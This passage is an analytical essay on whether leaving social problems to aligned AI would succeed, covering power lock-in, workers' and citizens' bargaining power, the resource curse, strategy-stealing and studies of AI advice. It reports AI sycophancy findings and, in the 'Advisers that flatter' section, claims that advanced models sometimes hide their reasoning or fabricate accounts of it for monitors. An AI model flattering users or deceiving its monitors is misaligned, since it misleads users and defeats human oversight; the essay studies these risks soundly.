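In a model where users and an AI respond to each other's stated confidence, the group goes wrong if they trust each other enough, and otherwise it finds the truth. With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for the group to go wrong, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. But trust may shrink as groups grow. If the AI gave each of the 100 users a weight of only 0.01, the group would go wrong only if people took the AI's confidence at more than face value. Nobody has measured whether trust between real chatbots and their users is above the threshold.

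Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. For 200 rounds they consulted an "authority", which was another copy of the model summarising their own views. On every subject, their opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the experimenters told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that might have changed their minds.

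The third part of the study uses about 838,000 real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over a year to test whether people's messages came to cover a narrower range of ideas, especially about morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, the range narrowed among messages to GPT-4 but widened among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure of variety, the trend turned downwards at all three of the model updates that Qiu and colleagues could test. They also looked at the heaviest 1% of users, adjusting for who the users were and how they used the service. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

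This is early evidence of a feedback loop, but Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. People who raise fewer moral subjects with a chatbot may hold the same opinions as before and still be willing to change them. The models were also far less capable and less widely used than today's. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, and AI companies are best placed to run one.

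*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a theoretical model that adds institutions to the loop between a person and a chatbot. Institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions, which may make the loop harder to escape. In the model, values can settle on a consensus that is worse for most groups, or even for all of them. Fixed values chosen by a developer also keep pulling subcultures closer together, even when their members have little influence on one another. If this happened in real societies, it would weaken deferral in a way that is hard to notice, because voters would keep their rights but fewer would think to ask for anything different.

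### Whether aligned AI could undo it

If a small group secures its position before excellent aligned AI arrives, and the AI is aligned with that group, it will help the group stay in power. MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to tell such people exactly how to keep it and how much they would gain by doing so, especially if they could expect to live for centuries.

People might use their own AI to resist a dominant regime, if it allowed them any. Finnveden and colleagues estimate what it would cost such a regime to assign one human-level AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. If computing kept getting cheaper at past rates, constant surveillance of one person would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year a decade later. They think a regime could manage with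 much less surveillance, because it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

The beneficiaries could also change their minds. MacAskill's idea of lock-in deliberately includes cases where those in power could reform society but don't. Even people with good intentions would have a reason to keep control, since giving it up might let a fascist movement take over later, and an honest adviser couldn't promise them otherwise.

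None of this applies to most early arrangements, such as a missing law in a country that still holds real elections. Aligned AI could help voters and legislators repair the damage. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people could even use AI to protect their ability to make such repairs, by building institutions that can change only in ways their founders approve of, such as through voting or moral reflection. For example, an AI-run army could be designed so that nobody could turn it against an election and it had to accept the result. Somebody would have to insist on this before the army was built, while its future commanders could still be outvoted.

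## Whether people would keep their bargaining power

Aligned AI could help voters repair a bad arrangement only if the people in charge had some reason to listen to them. The people in charge have such reasons today, because employers need staff, governments need taxes and soldiers, and businesses need customers. People who had none of these to offer could still ask for a share of the income from AI, but they would have little leverage if they were refused.

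### Why employers and governments make concessions

A strike works because the employer loses money while the workers stay home. If AI can do their jobs, the employer loses very little. Kulveit and colleagues expect other kinds of economic pressure to weaken too. Industries that many people consider harmful struggle to hire good staff today, but they could use AI instead. Boycotts would hurt less if households did a smaller share of the buying; in the US, consumer spending now equals about 70% of national output.

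Governments depend on people in more ways than companies do. They tax wages, recruit officials, and rely on most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Soldiers and police can also restrain a government by rebelling or refusing orders, but obedient machines would do neither. AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. Duvenaud said that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

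People without work would have more time to protest, but Duvenaud expects this to backfire. A state can tolerate people blocking roads while most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of people could block roads all day, Duvenaud thinks the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since it wouldn't need them to get to work. And if people without work all lived on a fixed public budget, one group could get more only if another got less, although they could campaign together for a bigger budget.

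Pensioners don't work and can't strike, but they still have considerable power because they vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. Their pensions therefore don't show that governments would support people who had no power. No society has yet had a population that it didn't need at all, so the evidence comes from cases where a government needed its people somewhat more or somewhat less.

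A field experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested one part of the mechanism, whether people demand more of a say when the state tries to tax them. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel studied a property tax campaign randomised across 356 neighbourhoods of a large city where most residents had never been asked to pay formal taxes. The campaign raised the share who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised political participation, such as going to government meetings or submitting evaluations of the government, by about 5 percentage points (31%).

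A government that taxed AI companies instead of households might therefore hear less from households. But the experiment measured what citizens did to make themselves heard, not what they obtained. People in an old democracy might also keep voting long after they stopped paying income tax.

### How ordinary people got the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did this because they feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with promises.

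In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In some years the poor can overthrow the government and take the country's capital, though the fighting destroys part of it. The rich can offer them money in those years, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. Suppose the poor would vote themselves $1,000 each a year if they could, and the rich would pay that much only in years when a revolution was possible. If one year in ten is like that, the promise is worth an average of $100 a year, while the vote is worth $1,000 a year because it lets the poor set taxes every year.

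Oddly, this means that people who can revolt more often need the vote less. If revolution were possible in nine years out of ten, the promise would be worth $900 a year, which might be enough to keep the peace. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state well before real democracy.

Their most detailed evidence is from Britain. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The next reform, in 1867, followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. It increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% by 1927. In Sweden, conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918 after labour protests that they saw as a revolutionary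 threat.

The timing of these reforms doesn't fit well with another explanation Acemoglu and Robinson consider, that elites simply came to believe in equality. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before most of the reforms. The 1867 reform is also evidence against the theory that politicians wanted the new voters' support. The Conservatives who passed it lost the next election, and it had added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong.

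Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women's suffrage in Britain, which they attribute mostly to changing attitudes. They don't think the suffragettes seriously threatened a revolution, despite bombing railway stations. Letting women vote also did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. People can therefore gain rights they have no power to extract, at least when the powerful lose little by granting them. This gives some hope for an economy so productive that the powerful would lose little by sharing.

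The history is persuasive, but it covers a few countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson say the American evidence is more mixed. The history also concerns a particular kind of leverage, since the poor in the model threaten to take the factories by force and never threaten to stop working in them. This threat would remain if AI replaced only workers, but could end if AI replaced soldiers and police.

The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that people are harder to exclude once they can vote and have formed parties. But France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the following year. An army of obedient machines would make it easier to exclude people. If citizens expect to lose their power to threaten the government for good, the model suggests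 they should ask for control over future decisions, because the government may stop any promised payments once they can no longer threaten it.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing many people. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and the best-studied ones get that money from oil. Their rulers can keep taxes low and use the oil money to reward the army and other important supporters.

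In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews this research and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. One analysis in the review pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic.

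In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that countries with oil may differ from other countries in lasting ways that also hold back democracy. They collected data going back to 1800 and looked at how each country changed as its resource income rose and fell. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew, while 19 seemed to become more democratic. They concluded that resource income does not generally make countries less democratic.

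In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They compare the study of the 53 countries to a medical trial without a control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries became much more so. After 1980, countries with little or no oil transitioned to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

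Andersen and Ross also explain why the effect appeared so late. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Most of the years in Haber and Menaldo's data come before that change, so what happened afterwards is hard to see in a single average.

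This is a good answer, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the averages include democracies, where other studies find no effect.

The evidence on how oil affects existing democracies is mixed. Ross cites some studies in which oil makes them more stable and others in which it doesn't. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and initially found evidence of a curse when they didn't account for earlier institutions that favoured democracy.

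Guyana is a useful recent case because it was a fragile democracy of about 800,000 people when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. In 2020 its ruling party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) used interviews, documents and measures of democracy in *Ballots over Barrels* to find out whether oil was responsible. They blame ethnic divisions, winner-take-all politics and the parties' weak commitment to democracy, all of which existed before the oil. Guyana has had large oil revenues for only a few years, so oil could still affect its democracy.

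A state run by AI could need its people even less than an oil state does. An oil state may not need their taxes, but it still needs them to staff ministries and fight. Swenson and Schmoll describe established democracies such as Norway as immune to the resource curse, but Norway has always needed its people's work. The studies support the fear that people without a vote would find it harder to get one, but give much less reason to think that people in an established democracy would lose theirs.

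People's bargaining power also depends on who collects the profits from AI. These now go mainly to companies, as profits from oil once did. A public fund that owned half of the leading AI companies, as Sanders has proposed, would bring some of those profits to the state and could make it less dependent on taxpayers. A law entitling citizens to direct payments would reduce this danger because officials would have less of the money to spend on keeping themselves in power.

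### Owning the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks people could lose their wages and still keep their economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, Davidson argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The owners could let AI invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy.

Davidson also considers AI systems that do earn wages. Companies can quickly make more computing power and run more copies, so competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Critics reply that some companies earn more than their costs and grow despite competition, and that AI systems could do the same. If AI wages stayed high, Davidson would have governments tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

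This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but a much weaker reply to the claim that the average household would. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated. Most people's main asset is their ability to work. Suppose someone has $50,000 in savings and expects to earn $50,000 a year for another 30 years. At a discount rate of 5%, those future wages are worth about $769,000 today. If AI makes the person's labour worthless, they lose 94% of the combined value of their savings and future wages before any investing begins.

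Kulveit also points out that people who live on investments or public payments depend on the state to enforce their property rights and collect taxes. Davidson asks why this would be worse than today, when all property already depends on the state. One answer is that people who lose their savings now can go back to work, whereas people who can't earn wages might starve. A government could therefore frighten them more with the same threat to take their money.

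Taxing AI might be as hard as taxing multinational companies. A business run by AI could describe spending on the AI's own interests as investment, and so avoid tax on it. Davidson worried that this could shift the economy towards AI's interests even if AI systems earned no wages.

People may also be unable to buy the assets that grow fastest. In 2025, a critic of Davidson's argument noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since moved to sell shares to the public, but people who buy at that point will have missed the earlier growth. Davidson replied that restrictions on who can invest would help the humans who are allowed to, at the expense of both AI systems and other people. That is a good defence of human ownership in general, but it also implies that households without access would lose out.

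The effect of slower growth adds up quickly. Suppose a household's wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 30%. After ten years the household is 63% richer, but its share of the total has fallen to about 12% of what it was:

1.05¹⁰ ÷ 1.30¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 ÷ 13.79 ≈ 0.12

A household that can invest in the same assets as everyone else and reinvests all its returns keeps the same share of wealth. But a household without wages has to live on its investments. Suppose it earns the full 30% a year and spends $20,000 at the end of each year. If it starts with $100,000, it has about $526,000 after ten years, but its share of wealth has fallen to 38% of what it was. If it starts with $50,000, it runs out of money in the sixth year.

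A smaller share of the economy matters little if people only want to live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues call this comfortable loss of influence *relative disempowerment*, and Duvenaud thinks it could last a long time and feel quite pleasant. The danger would come later, if the machine economy grew until land or energy became scarce and people had to outbid machines for it.

Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy as a precedent. Aristocrats owned land and had political connections, but they mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. An honest AI adviser might have told a duke to sell some land and buy shares in cotton mills, but that advice would have been useless to his farmhands, who had nothing to sell.

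### The strategy-stealing assumption

Davidson's argument is an example of what Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that a group of people with the help of aligned AI could do anything an unaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain influence over the long-run future.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence. The AI then has no advantage over any group, so each group should expect to end up with 1% of the influence, and humans as a whole should expect to keep 99%. These shares are averages, so they would also hold if one of the hundred parties, chosen at random, ended up with everything.

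The assumption concerns flexible influence, meaning influence that people can use later for whatever they decide they want. They could take years to decide while their AI systems competed on their behalf. Davidson describes an extreme version in which people wait in a bunker during a fierce economic or military contest, then take control of whatever their AI systems have won.

The assumption fails if aligned AI costs more to build or run, because people then can't copy the strategy at the same price. It can also fail if an AI has to keep checking what its owner wants while its rivals just pursue power. And people may not want to copy the strategy. One author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects some of them to accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Anyone who refused such a deal would have to compete with people who had more to spend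 now. Losses of this kind need not be total, as Christiano's example of people who care less about the future shows.

Even if the strategy-stealing assumption is correct, copying a strategy only preserves the share someone starts with. This is the most serious limitation for social problems. Someone who owns a thousandth of the world's wealth could keep a thousandth, but someone with no wealth would have nothing to invest. A law that gave every citizen a stake before the competition began would let many more people benefit from strategy-stealing.

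### What people still have to bargain with

Labour's share of US income was stable for a long time, which shows that earlier machines did not take away labour's role in the economy. But the figure Kulveit and colleagues cite predates today's AI systems, so it can't show how much bargaining power workers have since lost to those systems.

Employment figures could also be slow to show a loss of bargaining power. Suppose a company pays a worker $60,000 a year and could get the same work from AI for $40,000. The company can refuse a pay rise, or even demand a cut, without dismissing anyone. The worker has lost bargaining power but still counts as employed. An earlier sign would be pay falling in jobs that AI can do, relative to similar jobs that it can't.

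AI can also increase workers' leverage for a time. If it makes a skilled worker twice as productive but still depends on that worker's judgment, the employer loses twice as much output when the worker leaves. The added leverage lasts only while the employer can't get that judgment more cheaply elsewhere, so a period of rising pay wouldn't prove that workers would keep their leverage.

Soldiers seem to have kept more of their leverage, if Anthropic was right that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon refused to rule out that use, and soldiers would lose leverage quickly if the technology improved.

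### The leverage of AI researchers

AI researchers currently have unusual bargaining power because there are few of them and the race between AI companies is close. A company that lost many of its researchers could soon lose its lead, so the companies had a practical reason to pay attention when their employees called for a slower pace in July 2026.

AI researchers could lose their leverage before nurses or electricians do, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research first. If half of a company's researchers walk out, the company loses half its research when humans do all of it, but only 5% when AI systems do 90% and can carry on alone. Until AI systems can do that, the researchers who direct them may be harder to replace than ever.

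Human researchers would lose most of this leverage when a superhuman AI researcher arrives, which the AI Futures Project expects by mid-2028. They might still add something by working with it, but their threat to leave would be much weaker.

Once AI companies no longer need their employees, the employees could still tell the public what their company was doing, if they knew. Their bargaining power is therefore probably strongest now, and they would do best to use it to get protections that will last after they stop being needed, such as outside audits or binding limits on what a chief executive can order the AI to do. They may be less willing to push for a citizens' share, because many own stock in their employers and a law like Sanders's would take half of the company for the public.

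### Who could still secure a citizens' share

Ordinary voters could still get the law passed. They can elect legislators who support it, unions can strike for it, and a government that ignored a large majority would need human officials and police to keep enforcing its decisions. But Sanders's bill has little chance while Republicans control Congress, and many voters don't yet expect to need the money.

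Once AI can do AI research, the staff of AI companies will have much less influence over their employers. Most other workers could still strike, especially those whose jobs require physical work as well as judgment. But voters who want to regulate the companies would have less help from the staff, and the companies may by then be much richer and better able to lobby against regulation.

If AI later did most other jobs too, strikes would achieve little. Citizens would depend on elections, and on judges, officials and soldiers who were willing to enforce the results. Evidence from oil states suggests this could be enough in a country with strong democratic institutions, though every such country so far has still needed its people's work. A government might also automate its army before most jobs disappeared. Workers could then still shut down the economy, but the government would no longer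 have to worry about whether its soldiers would obey.

If machines did the work and the fighting, the law would depend on whoever controlled the machines. Those people might well pass it, out of kindness or because it would cost them little. But they could stop the payments whenever they liked, so citizens would be relying on the kind of promise that Europe's poor had good reason to distrust.

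## Whether good AI advice would arrive in time and be followed

Whoever controls the machines might still share the income from AI if a good adviser convinced them to. Most of the case for leaving social problems until later depends on such advisers. For the advice to change anything, an AI has to be able to work out what to do and be inclined to say so. The advice then has to reach the people who decide, and they have to follow it while the problem can still be solved.

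### Work that a computer can check

AI's most impressive intellectual results are in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that no one had proved in more than 150 years. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased research version of Claude produced the proof.

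A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim people meant to prove, but nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Automatic checking also makes training easier, because developers can let an AI attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it whenever a proof passes.

If nobody has written a formal version, people have to check the work. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. About 30 expert referees had a week to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. That is a lot of expert time for at most 50 answers, even in a subject where experts largely agree on what counts as correct.

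A law on the citizens' share is much harder to check. An AI could draft one in minutes and check that its clauses were consistent. But the only way to confirm that the law would survive thirty years of lobbying is to wait thirty years, and a country can't run ten versions of the law at once to compare them. Some of the questions are also moral, such as whether AI systems should receive a share, and people don't agree on what a right answer would look like.

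Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, worries that AI's philosophical competence will lag behind its other abilities. People can train an AI to do what they can grade, but they don't know how to grade philosophy reliably or even how they do it themselves. AI might then give people powerful new technologies long before it could help them decide how to use them.

An AI might notice this weakness and work on it. Greenblatt's plan for Redwood Research relies on AI systems improving their own judgment, but he warns that judgment could be hard to measure even if it can be improved. The systems then wouldn't know how much effort to put into improving it. Many different AI systems could check each piece of work, but this would be slow, and systems with similar training might make the same mistakes.

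Dai's concern is a good reason not to assume that an AI good at mathematics is also wise. But it doesn't show that AI advice would be worse than the advice politicians get now, since human advisers can't check their answers to these questions either. Much of the work on a citizens' share would be practical, such as comparing tax systems or finding loopholes, and AI could help with that without solving any philosophical problems.

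### Forecasts, which people can check later

Forecasting is a middle case, because people can check a forecast only once the outcome is known. *FutureEval spring results* describes a contest in early 2026 in which the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots in its tournament. Both teams answered 99 questions on subjects including politics, economics and health. A typical question was whether the US government would still class Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on May 1. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

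The professionals led one contest by an average of 1.25 points per question. They led the summer contest by 0.26 points (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither lead was statistically significant, so both contests were effectively ties. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

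score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave the correct answer a 70% probability, a 20-point deficit means the bots gave it about 57%, and a 0.26-point deficit means they gave it 69.8%. The bots closed nearly all of the gap in about a year, which is encouraging for anyone counting on AI to become a good adviser soon.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. It also mattered which bots were on the team. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a government couldn't get good advice just by asking as many AI systems as possible and combining their answers.

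Other comparisons also suggest that AI has caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that AI probably matches superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on that benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls thinking a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 20, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the leaderboard is public, and AFP later reported that AI systems took the top two places.

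Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, and it admits that its own comparisons with AI come from a small sample. But it is right that short-term questions limit what these contests can show. The spring questions all had answers by the end of May. No contest has tested the kind of long-range forecast a minister would need to judge how a law will affect the distribution of power in 2056.

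A minister would also need a different kind of forecast, because an AI recommending the law has to predict what would happen both with it and without it. Only one of those futures will occur, so nobody can score both predictions. The Metaculus results support deferring to AI on problems that give quick feedback, such as adjusting the size of a payment each year, but they are much weaker evidence about choices that a country makes once.

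### Advisers that flatter

An able adviser might still tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

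Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a more candid one. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted their AI more and were keener to use it again.

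In another experiment, some participants believed the advice came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. Their belief about the source made no significant difference to how much the flattery affected them. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect its readers.

These experiments measured what people intended to do about private quarrels right after a single conversation, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o. A minister also has rivals and officials who will object to a bad plan. But the preference for flattery fits Davidson's story, in which companies sell flattering AI because customers like it.

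*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied people's choices across a wide range of tasks and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The standard model in its experiment used flattering language, but talking to it still made people's choices more alike on average, and more accurate where a task had a correct answer. A more sycophantic version made their choices converge less. The experiment also found little evidence that competition or users' own preferences would make flattery more harmful.

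The two results may differ because people solving a problem usually want the right answer, while people in a quarrel often want to hear that they are right. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* acknowledges that flattery could have more effect when people's identities are involved. Politics often involves people's identities, so the paper's findings are more reassuring about the technical parts of a law than about whether to pass it.

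Developers can also reduce flattery. Anthropic studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic says it then trained newer models on examples of relationship guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and it improved on others too. Anthropic designed both the training and the test, but this is still good evidence that developers can improve an AI's disposition.

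Faults that nobody can see are harder to train out of an AI. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models inside the companies sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. An AI adviser that did this could give blunt, unwelcome advice that was still dishonest.

### People who give up their own judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a smaller version of the problem in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, collaborated on the study with researchers at Anthropic. The study looked for three risks: that the AI would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over actions that should express the user's values.

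One Claude model discarded conversations that clearly weren't relevant, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the results are better for comparing subjects than for exact counts.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software.

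In the worrying cases, users often asked Claude to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and they seldom objected to the answer. Some sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it at once. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave below-average ratings, but those who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. This is especially relevant to political advice because people may not notice when an AI misleads them, even if they notice when it makes them act out of character.

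Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose over the year. They can't say why, since people might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people might have started giving feedback. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own and usually couldn't tell what the user did next.

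The low rates are mildly reassuring for deferral, because most people seem to use AI without giving up their judgment. But about 40% of the conversations were about software, where the risk is small. Leaving social problems to AI would mean asking it about values and politics much more often, and those topics are closer to the ones where people gave up more of their judgment.

### Who gets the best advice

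Members of Britain's House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues. When the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Neither example shows that officials ask AI whether a policy is wise, but the second shows how quickly a government can replace an AI supplier it is unhappy with. That would be useful if the AI gave bad advice, but it would also let leaders replace an AI for giving honest advice.

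The most capable models may not reach governments at all. In November 2026, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

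AI companies were already restricting, or planning to restrict, access to some of their models' abilities. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a model the company had no plans to release, which Anthropic described as one of many experimental versions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely in September but to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

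Keeping the best models internal might be the safest choice, but it would be bad for a plan that leaves society's other problems to aligned AI. AI companies' executives would have better advice than the legislators deciding how to tax and regulate those companies. A company's AI could look for weaknesses in a citizens' share law that the legislature's AI had missed.

But legislators might not need the best model. Seven of the ten best bots in the spring Metaculus contest came from hobbyists, and the bot makers who answered a survey mostly used models that anyone could pay for. If advice of that quality is enough to draft a good law, the models that companies keep for internal use are a smaller problem for deferral. Those models matter more in bargaining, because a legislature with a good adviser can still lose to a company with a better one.

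Companies could also give selected officials access to their internal models, as OpenAI did with its trusted testers, but somebody would have to choose the officials. In June, investors and executives were already arguing about how much say the US government should have over access to the most advanced models. Several wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If a president's staff chose the officials, the opposition and the courts might have to wait for advice that the president was already using.

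### Following advice and surrendering to it

People can think advice is good without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who discussed a decision with an AI, people who discussed it with another person, and people who received no advice. Participants rated the quality of the AI's advice 3.72 on average, compared with 2.63 for the human advice. But neither kind of advice changed participants' choices when those choices had real rewards. Participants' confidence in their decisions also didn't differ significantly among the three groups.

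AI had much more influence in other experiments. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people's answers became more accurate after they talked to an AI. The professional analysts in Anthropic's trial usually chose the option their AI agent favoured.

This may be because the agent did part of the analysts' work. It could influence which facts they saw and how the options looked, whereas an AI that only discusses a decision leaves people with the views they started with. If so, leaders will follow AI more as they give it more of their work, whether or not its arguments persuade them. This would increase the influence of bad advice as much as that of good advice.

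It would also be difficult to tell whether a leader was using AI wisely. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors. A minister who follows an excellent adviser after careful thought acts the same as one who follows without thinking, until the adviser makes a mistake. An experiment could separate the two by giving officials a mixture of good and bad recommendations. Officials who followed 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones would be using their own judgment, while the decisions of those who followed 90% of both would be only as good as the AI's advice.

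None of these experiments tested advice that would reduce a leader's power. The participants had little reason to resist a correct answer once they saw it. A president might accept an AI's view on which vaccine to buy but reject its view on independent control of the army. Many structural problems persist because somebody powerful benefits from them, so the evidence for deferral to AI is weakest on these problems. Byrnes's doubt that AI can make unwise people wise applies here too, although a selfish leader may fully understand the advice.

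### How four likely steps can fail

Suppose each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The advice would then probably fail to solve the problem, even though each step was likely to succeed. The 80% is only an illustration. Given the evidence from 2026, someone might reasonably choose a higher number for ability on short-term questions and a lower one for heeding when the advice threatens the person receiving it.

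The steps probably aren't independent. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the failures always happen together and 20% if they never do, because each step then adds its own 20% to the overall chance of failure.

Failures might happen together because the same people influence several of the steps. A careful developer would probably work on both judgment and honesty, and a careful government would get access to good advice and take it seriously. Suppose half of possible futures are careful ones, where each step has a 98% chance of success, and in the other half each step has a 62% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all four succeed rises to about 54%.

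Success at one step can also make a later one less likely. An AI that is good at strategy may be too dangerous to release, so the people who need its advice don't get it. An honest AI may lose users to one that flatters them. If ability and honesty each had an 80% chance, but an able and honest AI had only a 60% chance of reaching the right people and a 60% chance of persuading them, the overall chance would be about 23%. Multiplying these chances is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

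A single calculation also leaves out later attempts. If a country had an independent 41% chance of solving the problem each year, it would have a 79% chance of solving it within three years. Assuming independence is realistic if the first attempt failed because the AI wasn't yet good enough, but much less so if the government understood the advice and rejected it, because it would probably do so again.

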